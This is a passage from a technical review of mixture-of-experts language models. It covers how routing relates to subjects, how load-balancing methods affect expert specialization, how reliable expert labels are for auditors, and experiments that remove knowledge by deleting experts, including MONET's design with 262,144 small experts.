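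Medical text contains medical words, so tokens alone might still explain these results. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared domains using only token types that appear in all of them. Shared tokens accounted for some of the overlap between domains, but the gap between same-domain and cross-domain text largely remained. The neurons that matter for a common word like "the" seem to depend partly on whether the surrounding text is about medicine or code.

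### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers examined | Main comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Tokens received by each expert | Other subjects | Little difference, some syntax |
| Wang and colleagues | Top experts, at the last token by default | Other subjects | The same experts dominate |
| Do and colleagues | Test scores after boosting an expert | The unmodified model | Scores rise |
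| Herbst and colleagues | Passages on which an expert has most effect | Passages for other experts in the layer | One narrow task per expert |
| Lasy and colleagues | Features that lead to an expert's selection | One subject per expert | Many unrelated features |
| Zhou and colleagues | Neurons inside experts | Other domains and random sets | Domain-specific neurons in mixed experts |

Findings about what an expert responds to depend a good deal on the unit of analysis. Suppose an expert has 100 important neurons, 50 for medicine and 50 for code, and the router uses it equally often for both. Counting tokens would show no preference, while examining the neurons would show that they divide evenly between the two subjects. Labeling the expert by the passages where it has the strongest effect could give a third answer. If the medical neurons have slightly larger outputs, the top 20 passages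 might all be medical, and the label would omit code.

An expert's preference for a subject can be too weak to notice at one token but obvious over a whole document. Suppose an expert processes 15% of the tokens in biology texts and 12% of those in legal texts. Whether it processes a single token is almost no evidence of which kind of text the token came from. Over 1,000 tokens, though, the expected counts are 150 and 120, a gap of about three standard deviations if the tokens are independent. EMO, a modified model covered later, takes advantage of this by grouping its experts by document during training.

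These studies don't separate format from length. Zhou and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions and longer written answers on similar material shared only about 35% of their important neurons, averaged over several cut-offs, while samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. The main tests by Wang and colleagues use multiple-choice questions for every domain, so part of what the domains have in common may be the format.

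What experts respond to can also vary between layers of the same model. Herbst and colleagues found that specialization in the words experts promote was sharpest in late layers, while the word-fragment expert was in the first layer. In the opening layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula assigns experts by token ID. A researcher who studied only those layers would conclude that routing depends on tokens alone, which is true there but may not hold in the rest of the model.

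Mixtral uses each expert at about the same rate in every subject, but it has only eight experts per layer, and this pattern may not hold for models with 64 or more.

The choice of baseline can even reverse how you interpret a result, since 11 clusters is a lot if you expected one but fairly few if you expected 17.

Jiang and colleagues and Xue and colleagues found that experts respond to tokens and syntax, but that description is too simple for the evidence available now. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict which experts would run from the current token alone, which worked moderately well in a middle layer of OLMoE (F1 of 0.56) but poorly in gpt-oss-20b (0.30). Using features of the hidden state, which also reflects context, raised the scores to 0.74 and 0.73. Along with the domain gap that remains on shared tokens, this indicates that routing in current models depends heavily on what the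 text is about or what the model is doing with it. There is still no dedicated biology expert, because each expert serves several subjects. Subjects differ somewhat in which experts they use and more in which neurons they use. The next section covers one proposed geometric explanation, based on how the router's directions line up with hidden states.

### What an auditor could do with expert labels

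The simplest use of expert labels is to narrow a search. An auditor worried about dangerous biology could look for labels that mention pathogens or laboratory methods, then study those experts. When a model gives a troubling answer, the auditor could also check which experts ran and read their labels. Once the labels exist, this check takes little extra compute because the model already selects experts as it runs.

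The auditor learns more when labels predict routing better. Lasy and colleagues retested their own method, RouterInterp, and Herbst and colleagues' earlier method on 15 passages that used an expert and 85 that didn't. The earlier method's F1 fell from above 0.8 to 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, while RouterInterp reached 0.49 and 0.60.

The drop is partly an effect of the test. Saying yes to every passage gets an F1 of 0.67 if half of the passages are positive, but only 0.26 if 15% are. The original 0.8 was therefore less impressive than it sounds, and 0.31 is barely better than always saying yes. Herbst and colleagues' labels also describe the passages on which an expert has its largest effect, whereas the new test counted any passage for which the router selected the expert. Lasy and colleagues also instructed their scoring model to be stricter. Even so, the older labels for 19%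 of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

Even RouterInterp's labels would leave an auditor with many errors. On gpt-oss-20b, one version had an average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64. If 15 of 100 passages used a typical expert, its label would flag about 20 passages, about ten of them correctly, and miss the other five that used it. The auditor would also have many labels to read, since each token in OLMoE passes through eight experts in each of 16 layers, 128 in all.

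Rare subjects are even harder to locate. A label based on the passages that activate an expert most strongly is unlikely to mention virology unless handling virology is one of the expert's main functions. The lack of a label about pathogens is therefore weak evidence that the model has no knowledge of them.

Labels also describe only one version of a model. Zhou and colleagues found that the importance of individual neurons changed a lot during OLMoE's pretraining, with a rank correlation of only 0.34 between the first and last checkpoints. The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on example responses, changed the rankings less, with a correlation between before and after of 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in another model, Instella. Later stages changed them very little. Labels made after supervised fine-tuning will therefore probably stay roughly accurate through the rest of post-training,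 although none of these studies tested this.

Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels of 30 OLMoE experts predict what the model will write, and not just when each expert will run. They wrote 20 sentences to suit each label. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the labeled expert should run on the final "the" and make "room" more likely. They then calculated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases, the labeled expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight. For sentences written for other experts, the router didn't choose it at all in 80% of cases.

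The labels clearly carry some information about when these experts run. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per layer for each token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert. The calculation also measures only an expert's direct effect on the output, not whether later layers would make up for its absence.

Auditors might learn more by looking for features inside each expert. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained a separate small dictionary of features for each expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. These dictionaries explained 52% of the variation in the experts' outputs, compared with 48% for dictionaries of the same total size that ignored which expert had run. Part of the advantage may come from geometry, because each expert can write to at most a quarter of the hidden state's dimensions, and knowing which expert ran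 reveals which part to expect. Bistras and Johnson haven't yet tested whether people can understand the features.

An auditor who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model needs more than labels; they need evidence that deleting a labeled expert removes the knowledge named in the label. None of these studies reports such evidence among its main results. Several removed or suppressed parts of a model for other reasons, with mixed results.

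Wang and colleagues suppressed the standing committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and retested the model on MMLU. Accuracy fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, to 9% for a middle layer and to 3% for the last. The middle layer's committee was a single expert. The model left 36% to 38% of questions unanswered, up from 3%.

With the last layer's committee suppressed, the model answered 62% of the questions but got only 3% of all questions right. About one answer in 20 was therefore correct, while guessing among four options would get one in four. The intervention seems to have broken the model's ability to take the test rather than made it forget the answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with suppressing other experts, so it isn't clear how much of the damage was specific to the committee.

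Developers sometimes delete experts to save memory. Zhou and colleagues compared one such method, REAP, with their own method of deleting neurons across all experts. On a model called GLM-4.7-Flash, REAP removed a quarter of the experts, and their method removed a quarter of the neurons. The model scored 61.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after REAP and 69.4 after neuron deletion, while its coding scores were within about a point of each other. REAP is designed to keep the model useful, but the model still lost more general knowledge with it, as you would expect if each expert holds a mixture.

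Deleting selected neurons gave a more promising result. Zhou and colleagues deleted half of the expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using text from 11 domains to decide which to keep. The model could then solve only 0.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test. When they chose the neurons using five domains of free-form writing instead, it solved 63.4%. Deleting the same number of neurons could therefore nearly eliminate an ability or preserve much of it, depending on which ones were deleted. But the researchers were trying to preserve coding, and the model that lost it was also worse at many other things.

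To show that an expert's label is reliable enough to guide the removal of knowledge, researchers would have to delete the expert and test the model for the named knowledge in several formats, since a model that can't answer multiple-choice questions may still explain the subject in prose. They would also have to check that unrelated abilities remain, and repeat the experiment with other experts that the router uses equally often. They would then have to retrain the reduced model briefly on related text, because knowledge that returns after a few examples was probably still in the model.

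## Why routing does not follow human categories

Both theory and experiments support two explanations for the mixed experts described above. First, the router can only separate tokens whose hidden states already differ, and training shapes those states for predicting text rather than sorting it by subject. Second, the most common form of load balancing penalizes a model for giving a subject its own experts.

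### The router sorts hidden states, not subjects

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the router is a linear map, which means that the gap between two tokens' scores depends only on the gap between their hidden states. Their Proposition 1 puts a limit on the gap in scores:

$$\lVert R h_i - R h_j \rVert \le \lVert R\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi (h_i - h_j) \rVert + \lVert R (I - \Pi)(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

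R is the router's table of numbers, and hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two tokens. Π keeps the part of a hidden state that lies along the main directions in which hidden states vary, and I − Π keeps the rest. Double bars around a vector give its length, and ‖RΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference along the main directions.

The proof separates the difference between the two hidden states into those two parts and applies the router to each. The length of the combined result is at most the sum of the two results' lengths. The last term is usually tiny because hidden states vary little outside the main directions. If two tokens are also close along the main directions, the right-hand side is small, so their scores must be similar.

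Tokens can get similar scores without having similar hidden states. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and expert A's score is the first number and expert B's is the second. Tokens with hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) are far apart but get identical scores. A layer with 64 experts and hidden states of 2,048 numbers has at least 1,984 independent directions that the router ignores in this way. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but its measurements on five models contradict "necessary". Tokens with similar hidden states got similar scores, but so did some tokens with different hidden states.

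Tokens with similar scores can still go to different experts, because a tiny change in score can reverse the order of two nearly tied experts. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the main 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert rarely changed, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

Proposition 1 would be true of any linear router, whatever its experts learned. It is useful because it shifts the question from the router to the hidden states, which do reflect broad subjects. In the middle layers of the five models, a web text and a mathematics text had less similar hidden states than two texts from the same collection, and pairs with less similar hidden states tended to use less similar experts. This would explain the partial specialization by subject that other researchers have observed.

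*Self-Routing* (2026) supports this account with a model that has no learned router. The model takes its expert scores directly from a few designated entries of the hidden state, and punctuation, function words and numbers still tend to go to particular experts. But the designated entries separated the experts more clearly than randomly chosen entries did, so the model had learned to put routing information there. Hidden states therefore also adapt to routing during training.

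### Where human intuition fails

Routing quickly stops making sense to a person when the distinctions are finer than web text versus mathematics. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 60 language models' solutions to 30 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routing, then compared the lists by Jaccard similarity.

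Expert use overlapped by about 60% between different models' solutions to the same problem, and by about as much between one model's solutions to different problems. It overlapped far more between one model's repeated solutions to the same problem. Which model wrote a solution apparently matters about as much as which problem it solves. All the problems are competition mathematics, so this test doesn't show that mathematics and law use the same experts.

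An auditor also cannot predict from a prompt which experts the answer will use. Researchers gave Ling-mini, an MoE model trained to follow instructions, three pairs of requests. The first pair asked about different concepts in the same style, the second asked for the same concept in plain or mathematical language, and the third asked for solutions to a problem in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs but diverged sharply for others. These are only three comparisons on one model, but they show that routing on a prompt can be a poor guide to routing on the answer.

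The most extreme case is gpt-oss-20b. In its later layers, the model used the same experts while reading a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen based on their use on a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on text that included the model's answers, so some experts that had looked dispensable were important for predicting the answers.

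They suggest that late layers are already preparing the reply, which gpt-oss-20b begins in much the same way whatever the question. They found no comparable collapse in a version of ERNIE-4.5 that doesn't produce long reasoning. This is another reason to be cautious about the "standing committee" in *The Illusion of Specialization*, which rests mostly on the last token of each prompt. Anyone planning excision also has reason to be cautious, because how much an expert is used on prompts is a poor guide to what deleting it would do.

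### How balancing can penalize a biology expert

Besides preventing routing collapse, load balancing keeps GPUs from waiting for one that holds an overloaded expert. Shazeer and colleagues also had to start training with roughly equal loads to avoid running out of memory.

The usual method adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average softmax weight that the router gives it. Developers multiply the penalty by a small constant before adding it. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a larger constant makes routing more even but can harm prediction when balancing conflicts with specialization.

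Suppose a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, and sends each token to one of them. It splits a biology document's tokens evenly between A and B, and a law document's tokens evenly between C and D. For simplicity, assume that each expert's average softmax weight equals its share of the tokens.

| Text used to calculate f and P | A | B | C | D | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology document alone | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2 |
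| Law document alone | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2 |
| Both documents together | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 4 × (4 × 1/16) = 1 |
| Any document spread evenly | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 4 × (4 × 1/16) = 1 |

The routing is the same in the first three rows. If the training program calculates a penalty for each document and averages the two, the result is 2. If it averages the shares and weights over both documents and then calculates one penalty, it gets 1, as low as for perfectly even use.

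Training can't adjust the share of tokens fᵢ smoothly because it is based on a count, so the pressure acts on the weights Pᵢ, in proportion to n × fᵢ. For the biology document alone, the pressure is 2 on A and B and 0 on C and D, so training shifts biology tokens toward C and D. When both documents are counted together, the pressure is 1 on every expert. Because the weights always add up to one, shifting weight between experts then gains nothing, and the biology experts can stay as they are.

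### The Qwen team's experiment

In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out that common training software calculates the penalty separately for each micro-batch, the group of sequences that a GPU processes. A micro-batch holds only a handful of sequences, often from one subject, so the software penalizes the grouping in the example. The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, had the GPUs share their token counts before calculating the penalty. This adds little communication because each GPU sends only one number per expert.

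They trained models of three sizes both ways. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences counted together | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 | 8.167 → 8.038 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 | 5.778 → 5.603 |
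| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 | 5.862 → 5.779 |

Counting more sequences helped because the text was more varied, not because a larger sample made the estimates less noisy. Qiu and colleagues tested this by calculating the penalty on a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch. Weakening the micro-batch penalty instead barely helped, with perplexity no lower than 8.154.

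No expert processed more than 15% of the code or mathematics tokens under micro-batch balancing, but many processed over 20% of the mathematics tokens under global balancing. The router sent several kinds of Chinese text to similar experts, which hardly overlapped with the busiest experts for code. General English text had few heavily used experts. These results only measure selective use, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test specialization more rigorously.

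Global balancing also helps more when it is used from the start. In a longer run of the 3.4-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 7.383 with micro-batch balancing and 7.199 with global balancing. Switching from micro-batch to global balancing a tenth of the way through training gave 7.283, only slightly more than half of the improvement. Routing patterns are set early in training, so a developer who wants different subjects to use different experts has to plan for it from the start.

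The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a similar pattern. In a model with a billion parameters, balancing the use of experts within each sequence gave a prediction error of 2.258, and balancing it across each batch gave 2.253. The difference is small, but it was the same in a model with three billion parameters. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that Qwen has since used global balancing in a large released model, Qwen3-235B-A22B.

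### Why a narrow batch could hide its own subject

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a possible explanation for the Qwen result in their Proposition 2. They write each hidden state in a batch as a shared part plus an individual part, h = μ + ξ, where the individual parts average to zero. They also simplify the balancing penalty to the squared distance between the average softmax weights and an even split.

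When scores are small, softmax is close to a straight line. Averaging over the batch then cancels the individual parts and leaves only the effect of μ. The penalty becomes approximately

$$L \approx \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( (R\mu)_i - \overline{R\mu} \big)^2$$

where (Rμ)ᵢ is what the shared part adds to expert i's score and the bar marks the average over experts. The penalty is lowest when μ adds the same amount to every score. Adding 1 to all four scores in a layer changes neither the softmax weights nor the choice of experts, so μ no longer affects routing.

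If a batch contains only biology, μ includes whatever marks the text as biology, and balancing trains the router to ignore it. The next batch may be all law, and the router is then trained to ignore a different μ. In a varied batch, μ contains only what all the text has in common, so the differences between subjects remain in ξ, where the router can still use them.

The proof assumes that the router is trained only to balance loads and that its scores are small. Real training also rewards prediction, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect the router to weaken shared directions, not erase them. They found this weakening in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, both trained with a balancing penalty, but not in Trinity-Mini or Moonlight, which were balanced without one. Trinity-Mini and Moonlight also used a different training algorithm, Muon, which may change how similar the hidden states are, so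 the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of Muon.

### Balancing without a penalty

The penalty-free method is the adjustable bias that DeepSeek-V3 adds to each expert's score. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give the rule for updating it after each batch:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

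Here cᵢ is the number of tokens expert i received, c̄ is the average over experts, and u is a small step, 0.001 in the main runs. In a three-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 7.97 to 7.92. The busiest expert's excess over an even share, averaged across layers, fell from 52% to 4%.

Because the rule adds nothing to the loss, it doesn't push the router to ignore a shared direction. If μ adds 2 to expert A's score on every token, the bias can subtract 2 when the router picks experts, without changing the router's own numbers. The bias is the same for every token in a batch, so it can't force each document to spread over all the experts.

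Balancing over too little text still hurt performance when the bias method replaced the penalty. When Qiu and colleagues tried the method on their 3.4-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 8.521 with four sequences counted together and 8.080 with 512.

### Whether legibility and efficiency conflict

For the most part, legibility was simply never an objective. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, show how much room the standard loss leaves. They split the diversity of routing into two parts:

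$$D_{\text{total}} = D_{\text{between subjects}} + D_{\text{within subjects}}$$

In the example, the four experts are used equally often, so knowing which one a token used gives two bits of information. If biology uses A and B and law uses C and D, one bit identifies the subject and the other identifies which of that subject's two experts was used. If both subjects use all four evenly, neither bit identifies the subject. The balancing penalty over the two documents is 1 in both cases, so balancing over varied text allows experts to divide by subject but does not favor that division.

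Li, Chen and colleagues added a training term that rewards a model for using different experts for different subjects, based on labels for 49 topics. The average benchmark score of their 15-billion-parameter model rose from 35.59 to 36.65, while training slowed by about 2%. Half of that gain came from a single science test, and several scores were not far above guessing, so it is uncertain whether the model's ability improved, but there was no sign of a serious loss. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) likewise reports that the form of routing doesn't determine how well a model eventually predicts text, and that scoring experts by the angle between vectors makes their functions easier to interpret.

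Global balancing can make the hardware less efficient. It slowed training of Qwen's 43-billion-parameter model by 5.8%, mostly because some experts were overloaded at any given moment. Adding back a very weak micro-batch penalty cut the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. The problem is harder to fix when serving a model, because users may suddenly send mostly code, and the GPUs that hold the code experts then become a bottleneck. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists such shifts as a drawback of batch-level balancing. *vExpert* (2026) found that load was still uneven in some layers of DeepSeek-V3.1, and redistributing it cut the delay in one layer by 30%.

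Lasy and colleagues suggest that grouping knowledge by subject may use an expert's parameters inefficiently. Features that share neurons interfere when they occur together, so sharing causes less interference between features that rarely appear together. Medical terms and the names of electronic components seldom appear in the same sentence, so an expert that handles both may use its parameters better than one that handles only medicine. This argument is theoretical, and they haven't trained models to test it. The gains from global balancing don't refute it, because an expert can process far more mathematics than its neighbors and still have several unrelated functions.

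## MONET: 262,144 small experts per layer

Dai and colleagues expected an expert to mix unrelated knowledge when a layer has only 8 or 16 experts. If so, a layer with far more experts might avoid the problem. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built language models with 262,144 experts in every layer, each small enough that it might handle a single concept. They reported that removing the experts for a school subject, a programming language or toxic speech took away that ability without degrading the model's general performance. Their largest model has 4.1 billion parameters, so these are small-scale results.

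### Why not interpret the model after training

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Researchers usually separate the concepts in polysemantic neurons with a sparse autoencoder, which Lasy and colleagues used to find the features behind routing. Because researchers train the autoencoder after the language model is finished, the model never learned to work with the autoencoder's reconstructions of its hidden states.

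The autoencoder never reproduces the hidden state exactly. If the hidden state is (3.0, 1.0, 0.2), it might return (2.9, 1.1, 0). A researcher who edits features this way passes these errors on along with the edit, and a later layer's computation may depend on the missing 0.2.

Park and colleagues measured the damage on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with published autoencoders. Its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 57.1% to 47.3% when autoencoders reconstructed the feed-forward outputs, and to 33.7% when they reconstructed the hidden states. Guessing would score about 32%. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* reports that an autoencoder also worsened the perplexity of an older model, GPT-2 small, on web text, from 22.8 to 31.6.

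### A million experts, and the memory they need

MONET builds on PEER, a Google DeepMind design introduced in *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024). Each PEER layer has 1,048,576 experts, each a single neuron. An ordinary router would have to calculate more than a million scores for every token.

PEER avoids this by arranging the experts in a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. The router scores the rows and columns separately, and an expert's score is its row's score plus its column's. To find the best 16 experts, it only has to compare the 256 where the top 16 rows and top 16 columns cross. An expert in any other row can't be among the best 16, because the experts in its column that are in the top 16 rows all score higher. Eight routers, called heads, each choose 16 experts this way, so up to 128 neurons run for each token.

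He wanted to make models more efficient, not easier to interpret. He replaced one feed-forward layer in the middle of each model and compared designs with the same training compute. At the larger of two budgets, perplexity on web text was 16.45 with PEER, 17.12 with a conventional MoE layer of 128 experts, and 18.31 for a dense model.

PEER needs a lot of memory. Park and colleagues calculate that a million PEER experts take 4.3 billion parameters per layer when the hidden state has 2,048 numbers. Using them throughout a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would add 103 billion parameters.

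PEER can also be slow, because the neurons a token needs are scattered around memory. *MoRE* (2026) compares PEER with a rival design at equal active compute. The two reached similar perplexity after a billion tokens, but PEER took 390 minutes and the rival took 26 minutes. *OmniMoE* (2026) also calls scattered memory access the main obstacle to very small experts, and reorders the computation so that requests for the same expert run together.

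### How MONET builds experts from halves

Park and colleagues reduced the memory by cutting each expert in two and letting experts share halves. In their 1.4-billion-parameter model, an expert has 16 neurons. The simpler version, horizontal decomposition, works as follows:

1. Each layer stores 512 bottom halves, which turn the hidden state into 16 neuron activations, and 512 top halves, which turn 16 activations into an output.
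2. Any bottom half can join any top half, which gives 512 × 512, or 262,144, possible experts.
3. One router weights the bottom halves and another weights the top halves. An expert's weight is the product of the two.

The expert made from bottom half i and top half j computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

where Uᵢ and Vⱼ are the tables of numbers in the two halves, bᵢ and cⱼ are small learned adjustments, and σ sets negative activations to zero and squares the rest.

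With N experts of m neurons each and a hidden state of d numbers, the two ways of storing them compare like this, leaving out the small adjustments:

$$\text{separate experts: } 2Nmd \qquad \text{shared halves: } 2\sqrt{N}\,md$$

Building this model's experts from shared halves takes 33.6 million parameters per layer, compared with 17.2 billion for separate experts. With shared halves, quadrupling the number of experts would only double the number of parameters.

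However, the experts are far from independent. The 512 experts that share a bottom half all detect the same 16 patterns and differ only in what they output in response. A routing head also can't choose each pair of halves separately. If it selects bottom halves 1 and 2 and top halves 3 and 4, it gets experts (1,3), (1,4), (2,3) and (2,4), even if only (1,3) and (2,4) were useful. But the model has eight heads, so one head can choose (1,3) and another (2,4).

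In the other version, vertical decomposition, each half supplies half of an expert's neurons and half of its output. This version needs about the same storage and generally scored better.

Training adds two terms to the loss. One pushes the routers to use all the halves evenly, and the other rewards them for putting most of their weight on one half per token. The second term rewards a kind of specialization, but neither term refers to subjects, so Biderman's point that training follows only what is in the loss still applies.

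### An ordinary layer with most of its neurons silenced

The LessWrong post *Monet: Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers Explained* points out that the 512 bottom halves contain 8,192 neurons in total. That is four times the length of the hidden state, the same as in an ordinary feed-forward layer. The horizontal version of MONET can therefore be seen as an ordinary layer with two changes.

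With four halves of each kind and two neurons per half, the layer has eight neurons. To run expert (1,3), it keeps the activations of neurons 1 and 2, which belong to bottom half 1, and sets the rest to zero. It then moves those two activations to positions 5 and 6, where top half 3 uses them as input. Zeroing the other neurons is the same kind of forced sparsity that makes autoencoder features readable. Moving the activations lets the layer combine any detected pattern with any output, so it can do more than a layer that only zeroes most of its neurons.

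This also shows why MONET doesn't save compute. It calculates all 8,192 activations for every token and then multiplies most of them by zero. Park and colleagues chose this design because sending tokens to 262,144 separate experts would be impractical on current hardware. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model needs 8% more operations than the matched dense model when it reuses routing decisions for four layers at a time, and 29% more when it doesn't.

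The LessWrong explanation suggests using software that skips the silenced blocks, but its writer hadn't tested the idea. As it stands, MONET lacks the compute savings that were the main reason developers adopted MoE models.

### Scores against dense models

Park and colleagues trained MONET models of three sizes, and dense models with Meta's LLaMA design, on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, with either no worked examples or five in the prompt. The MONET scores are for the vertical version.

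| MONET parameters | Dense parameters | No examples: MONET | No examples: dense | Five examples: MONET | Five examples: dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 million | 770 million | 45.3 | 46.3 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 47.8 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| 4.1 billion | 3.8 billion | 51.1 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The dense model scored higher in every comparison, despite having slightly fewer parameters. The gaps were small, but the largest was at the largest size, and three sizes are too few to tell whether the gap would keep growing. The horizontal version scored 1.7 to 3.2 points below the dense models.

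An ordinary MoE model did better for its compute. OLMoE, with 1.3 billion active parameters, scored 50.2 with no examples in the prompt after training on 100 billion tokens, against 47.8 for the 1.4-billion-parameter MONET. But the comparison is only rough, because OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters in total and Park and colleagues didn't train it.

### Removing a school subject

To find the biology experts, Park and colleagues compared each expert's routing probability on questions from 14 subject areas of MMLU. An expert counted as a biology expert if its probability for biology was at least twice that for any other subject. About 2.5% of experts qualified. The researchers removed them, retested the 1.4-billion-parameter model on all 14 subjects, and then repeated the process for each of the other subjects.

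Removing the biology experts lowered biology accuracy from 40.5% to 35.8%, and accuracy in the other subjects fell by 0.4 points on average. Removing the chemistry experts lowered chemistry accuracy from 29.6% to 24.1%. But removing the law experts lowered law accuracy by only 0.8 points, and removing the computer science experts lowered computer science accuracy by only 1.1 points.

The researchers tried to do the same to other models. These are averages over the 14 removals:

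| Model | What they removed | Drop in the target subject | Drop in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONET | Experts that favor the subject at least twofold | 2.7 points | 0.2 points |
| OLMoE | Experts most active on the subject | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Dense LLaMA | Neurons associated with the subject | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |

MONET's removals were much more selective. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose which experts to remove, since no OLMoE expert passed the twofold test and they had to use a looser one. But the lack of a passing expert also fits the evidence that experts in standard models serve several subjects.

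Park and colleagues also use Gemma 2 with autoencoders as a baseline, and report that suppressing one subject's features hurt every subject. According to the LessWrong explanation, the autoencoders' accumulated errors were probably to blame, and the detailed scores support this. Gemma scored 53.8% on biology normally, 49.1% with the autoencoders running, and 49.3% when the biology features were also suppressed. The suppression itself had almost no effect on the biology score, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well MONET removes knowledge.

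Removal can be selective without being thorough. The original model's biology score was about 15 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and removing the experts eliminated less than a third of that margin. The chemistry score fell to chance, but it started less than five points above it. The 4.1-point drop in engineering is six questions out of 145. A model this weak knows too little about most subjects for the test to show whether removal would work on detailed expertise.

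The researchers also didn't delete the parameters. Each half belongs to 512 experts, so other experts still use bottom half 1 and top half 3 after expert (1,3) is removed. A half could be deleted only if all 512 of its experts were unwanted. One of the researchers told the writer of the LessWrong explanation that they expanded the shared computation into individual experts and masked the unwanted ones, which takes more memory and compute than running MONET normally. If a developer released the model's parameters with a mask, anyone who downloaded them could leave the mask out. MONET as tested is therefore better suited to a developer who controls how the model runs than to one who wants to release a model with the knowledge gone. Park and colleagues didn't retrain the reduced model to see whether the knowledge returned, a test included in the REX study, covered later.

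### Removing a programming language

The strongest results come from a 1.4-billion-parameter version trained on code. The researchers used the same kind of test to find experts for six programming languages, then removed one language's experts at a time. The scores are the percentage of programming problems the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

| Language removed | Score before | Score after | Average change in the other five |
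|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

Removing the experts that favor a language nearly eliminated the model's ability in Python, Lua and PHP, with little damage elsewhere. Removing the Java experts caused the worst side effect, a 5.3-point drop in the Python score. JavaScript lost the most experts, 11% of the total, yet its score fell the least, so the number of experts that favor a language is a poor guide to how much the model depends on them.

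Programming languages may be an unusually easy case. Each has its own keywords and punctuation, which a router can recognize at almost every token, whereas biology and chemistry share most of their vocabulary. The model's answers after Python was removed also suggest that it lost the tendency to write Python more than the ability to solve the problems. Asked to complete a Python function that returns the length of a string, it began a C-style main function. For another problem, it wrote a script that starts web servers.

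### Removing toxic speech

To reduce toxicity, Park and colleagues removed experts whose routing scores had a correlation with the toxicity of the text above a threshold. They then gave the model toxic prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. Before removal, 93% of these prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. Removing 4.1% of experts cut this to 77% and left the average benchmark score at 47.8. Removing 14.4% cut it to 56% and lowered the benchmark score to 46.7.

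An expert's activity can correlate with toxic text even if the expert doesn't specialize in toxicity. One such expert responds to "damn", including in "damn good". Another responds to words for diseases and infections, and its correlation of 0.34 is high enough that even the most lenient threshold would remove it. Removing such experts makes some words less likely, but could also remove harmless medical knowledge.

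### Whether small experts have one meaning each

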